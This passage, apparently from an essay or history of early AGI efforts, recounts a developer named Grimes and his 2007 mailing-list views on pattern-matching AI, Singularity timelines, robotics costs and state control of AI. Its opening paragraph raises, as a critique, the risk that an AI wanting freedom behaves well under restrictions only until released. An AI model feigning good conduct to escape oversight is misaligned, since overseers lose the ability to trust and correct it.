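This is sensible, but it works only if good behavior under restrictions predicts good behavior without them. An AI that wanted its freedom would have good reason to behave well until it was released. The plan also fits badly with the balance of power, because if Grimes held his genie back until he trusted it, a less careful team could overtake him and the genie would be too weak to fight anybody.

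### Grimes on the AGI list in 2007

By the summer of 2007 Grimes had a theory to go with the testbench, and he defended it on a mailing list for AGI developers. He claimed that every AI is at its core a pattern-matching machine. Developers could add other functions, he said, but the pattern matcher alone would still be a formidable intelligence.

Grimes argued that the core must be fairly simple because human DNA has only about 30,000 genes and perhaps as many regulatory sequences. This limits the complexity of the whole organism, including the brain. He also argued that the cortex is so regular that it must be close to a blank slate. One critic replied that we already have all the genetic information needed to build a human and still don't understand much of it. This is a good reply because a short program can be very hard to find. The critic also said that the brain develops in much the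 same way in every culture, so the genes must specify its structure.

The same critic thought that a mere pattern matcher could not even add two and two. The evidence now favors Grimes on this point, since neural networks that start with very little built-in knowledge have learned arithmetic and much harder mathematics.

Grimes was less careful with evidence. He had read an article about an image-retrieval system and thought it extremely likely that its algorithm could produce general intelligence, because it performed as he would expect such an algorithm to. Another subscriber noted that the article did not say whether clicking on a picture of a dog running across a lawn would bring up more dogs or more brown objects on green backgrounds. Grimes asked whether that really mattered. It surely did, because only the first result would suggest that the system had anything like the concept of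 a dog.

Grimes expected the midpoint of the Singularity as early as 2009 and called 2012 ridiculously pessimistic. He planned to combine the existing pieces in one system, using an interpreted language so that programmers could change it while it was running. Squeak came close to what he wanted, but it could not use more than one processor. Goertzel favored training AIs in a virtual world, where every agent after the first is practically free. Grimes thought that building one could double or triple the project's cost, and preferred a modest robotics lab with cameras, manipulators and cheap mobile platforms for about $50,000. When someone asked for a demonstration, he said it would come six months after he somehow got ten million dollars.

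Grimes also complained that Singularitarians longed for a radically different existence but that most did nothing visible to bring it about. He said that some, like Kurzweil, made predictions and pushed them back when the dates got uncomfortably close, while others were too busy building personality cults around themselves. These complaints may be true of some people, but they have no bearing on whether Friendly AI is possible or desirable.

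Grimes worried more about who would own AI than about extinction. If Singularitarians did nothing, he expected a fairly mild outcome, with capable androids, mass layoffs and slow progress in medicine. But he thought the source code of the first AI would become a trade secret and then a state secret, and the authorities would watch every computer powerful enough to run a copy. Independent researchers would have to stop, and older people might die while bureaucracy delayed life extension. By 2007 he was worried that companies and governments would keep AI for themselves, whereas in 2002 he had worried about one AI ruling the world.
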